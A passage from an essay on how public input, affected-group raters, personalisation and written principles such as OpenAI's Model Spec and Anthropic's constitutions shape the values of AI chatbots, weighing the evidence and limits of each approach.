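In the Anthropic project, members of the public wrote the rules and voted on them using Polis, an online platform for large group discussions. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting constitution. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report that the model was less biased on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on other tasks. This is good evidence that a company can let the public write rules without making its model less capable, but it doesn't show that the rules were fair to people outside the United States, who also use Anthropic's models. The project was an experiment, so Anthropic remained free to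 decide which rules, if any, to use in its commercial chatbots.

OpenAI did change its rules. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) explains that the company had already drawn on pilot studies with about 1,000 people for an earlier revision. In the later project, participants ranked answers without ever reading the Spec, and a version of GPT-5 ranked the same answers according to it. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

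The 80% measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec, so it is weaker evidence of public support for the Spec than it sounds. OpenAI acknowledges that it had previously trained this model on data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how it applied the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training. If the figure counts pairs of answers, random rankings would have agreed half the time.

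OpenAI then looked for changes to the Spec that would bring it closer to people's rankings. In one version, a reasoning model proposed changes and tested whether they improved agreement. In another, a researcher read people's explanations and wrote the proposals. The researcher noticed, for example, that people would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated version missed. OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions.

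Two outside summaries list the main results. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, party or politician, as long as the content doesn't exploit people's particular characteristics to manipulate them. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that many participants also wanted the models to tailor political content to particular audiences, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Many participants also supported allowing erotica for adults, and OpenAI postponed that decision until it had done more research and product work.

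OpenAI has a reasonable argument for refusing tailored political content. Participants judged one prompt at a time, and one persuasive message to one voter can look harmless even if a million such messages would not. But OpenAI could have explained this risk to participants and asked them again. It didn't check its final proposals with them either. The participants gave OpenAI evidence about public opinion, in Coyne's terms, but had no authority over the result. OpenAI was also less willing to change its highest-ranking rules, so the public had the least influence on the rules that users can't override.

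### The people most affected

Some people have more at stake in an answer than others, and may notice harms that a random sample would miss. González Barman and colleagues base this argument on work in the philosophy of science about how social position influences what people see. Primatologists long emphasised how males shaped social hierarchies, and overlooked the active role of females until more women entered the field. Similarly, someone who has recovered from an eating disorder may recognise that a cheerful remark about willpower is dangerous where other raters see only encouragement.

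A representative sample of 100 people might include only one or two who had ever had an eating disorder, and the others could easily outvote them. González Barman and colleagues therefore ask whether developers should recruit extra raters from marginalised groups, especially if the training text underrepresents their views.

It is often hard to say who is most affected. An answer about police budgets concerns people the police often stop, people who live in high-crime areas, and police officers. In the abortion debate, people disagree about whether a fetus is one of those affected. Members of a group also disagree among themselves, as Ali and colleagues found, so a few can't speak for the rest. These are good reasons to consult affected people about possible harms, but they make it risky to leave the whole decision to one affected group.

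González Barman and colleagues suggest that a panel of people with diverse perspectives and values write the raters' instructions and handle cases where a rater seems to break them. The panel could ask whether the rater made a mistake or held a reasonable view that the instructions overlooked. They also suggest having some raters judge as liberals and others as conservatives, so that their judgements differ.

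The panel would need limits, since some members might hold racist or sexist views. González Barman and colleagues propose the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a minimum standard because many countries already accept it, at least in law. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) likewise calls human rights "paramount" to the company's mission. Such a standard could rule out an answer that defends torture, but it gives little guidance on the size of a police budget or on abortion, where both sides appeal to rights.

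Someone also has to choose the panel, most likely the company. Like the arm's-length agencies in Coyne's comparison, the panel would then need protection from the body that appointed it. For example, its members could serve fixed terms, and the company could commit to following the panel's decisions or explaining publicly why it hadn't.

### Each user for themselves

Personalisation would avoid much of this by letting users decide. Gârbacea calls for *bounded personalisation*, in which a chatbot adapts freely to each user's preferred tone, format and level of detail. On political and moral topics, it would adapt only with safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what it has inferred about them. Facts, safety rules and protections for other people would stay the same for everyone.

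Gârbacea claims that personalisation helps people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off. This is plausible for style but less convincing for politics. If a chatbot always presents the police budget as its user already sees it, the user may never see a good argument for the other side, and public debate suffers too. Gârbacea accepts that personalised systems could create such filter bubbles and lock people into their current values. They could also gradually change what users want in ways that suit the company.

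Gârbacea replies that a single chatbot for everyone has the opposite problem. In one study Gârbacea cites, extensive use of language models led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. The increase might mean that people had become more balanced or had stopped saying what they thought.

It is also unclear how many people want a chatbot that shares their values. PRISM's participants rated the importance of various chatbot qualities from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, while alignment with the participant's own values averaged 54, with ratings spread widely above and below that. A company that personalised political answers by default would give many people something they hadn't asked for.

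OpenAI's Spec takes a middle course. Users can set the tone indirectly, for example by writing casually, but they must explicitly ask for a one-sided answer because objectivity is the default. This rule respects the user's choice and makes the chatbot less likely to drift unnoticed towards the user's politics.

Personalisation can't settle disputes about harm to others. Suppose a landlord asks for help to frighten a tenant into leaving. The tenant isn't part of the conversation and has no settings to adjust. Gârbacea wants universal rules for such cases, set through open deliberation that people can contest. Companies would still have to decide who takes part and where personal preference ends. Opponents of abortion, for example, think it harms a third party, so they would not accept letting each user choose how a chatbot answers questions about it.

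### Do written principles remove the problem?

Companies can also rely less on raters by writing down what they want and having a model apply it. Anthropic introduced one such method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. The model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. A model then provides AI feedback by judging which of two answers follows a principle better. In the original version, people still ranked answers for helpfulness. González Barman and colleagues note that AI feedback has much the same problems as human feedback, because someone has to choose the principles.

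A more intelligent model wouldn't remove the need to choose whose judgements count. OpenAI rejects the idea that an advanced model could work out everything from an instruction such as "be helpful and safe". Intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, but it doesn't determine how to balance competing values when people disagree about them.

Writing the principles down has advantages. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The Spec says the model should provide the plan, and that opening with questions about whether the business is ethical would break the rules. Readers who think this is wrong can see what OpenAI decided and argue against it. If OpenAI had taught the model the same behaviour only through thousands of private rankings, outsiders would have had to infer the rule from the chatbot's answers and couldn't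 have known whether it was intentional.

A public text also allows detailed criticism. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls an earlier version of the spec a good but imperfect attempt and says its examples are often too convenient. It also warns that a good public specification would be "cold comfort" if the company wrote a different one for its internal models. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity, so a leaked message that did so would be clear evidence that the company had broken its promise.

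The text doesn't fully determine how a model behaves. OpenAI says that the Spec leaves out some internal policy distinctions, that training can lag behind it, and that its models don't yet follow it completely. It has published a set of tests to measure the gap. Following the rules also requires interpretation. Under one rule, the model should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum". OpenAI acknowledges that people could read this in many ways, and that the reading can depend on which model applies it.

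Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude gives the model even more discretion. It relies mainly on explanations and the model's judgement, with only a few fixed rules. This may work better in situations nobody foresaw, but readers will find it harder to predict what the chatbot will say about abortion or to prove that an answer broke the rules.

People still make many of the decisions, even if fewer of them are raters. Employees write the principles, choose the examples and check how the model interprets them. Raters' past choices can also still influence the model that does the judging, as they probably did in OpenAI's survey. When training produces behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI says it changes either the behaviour or the Spec, so someone at the company has to decide which was wrong.
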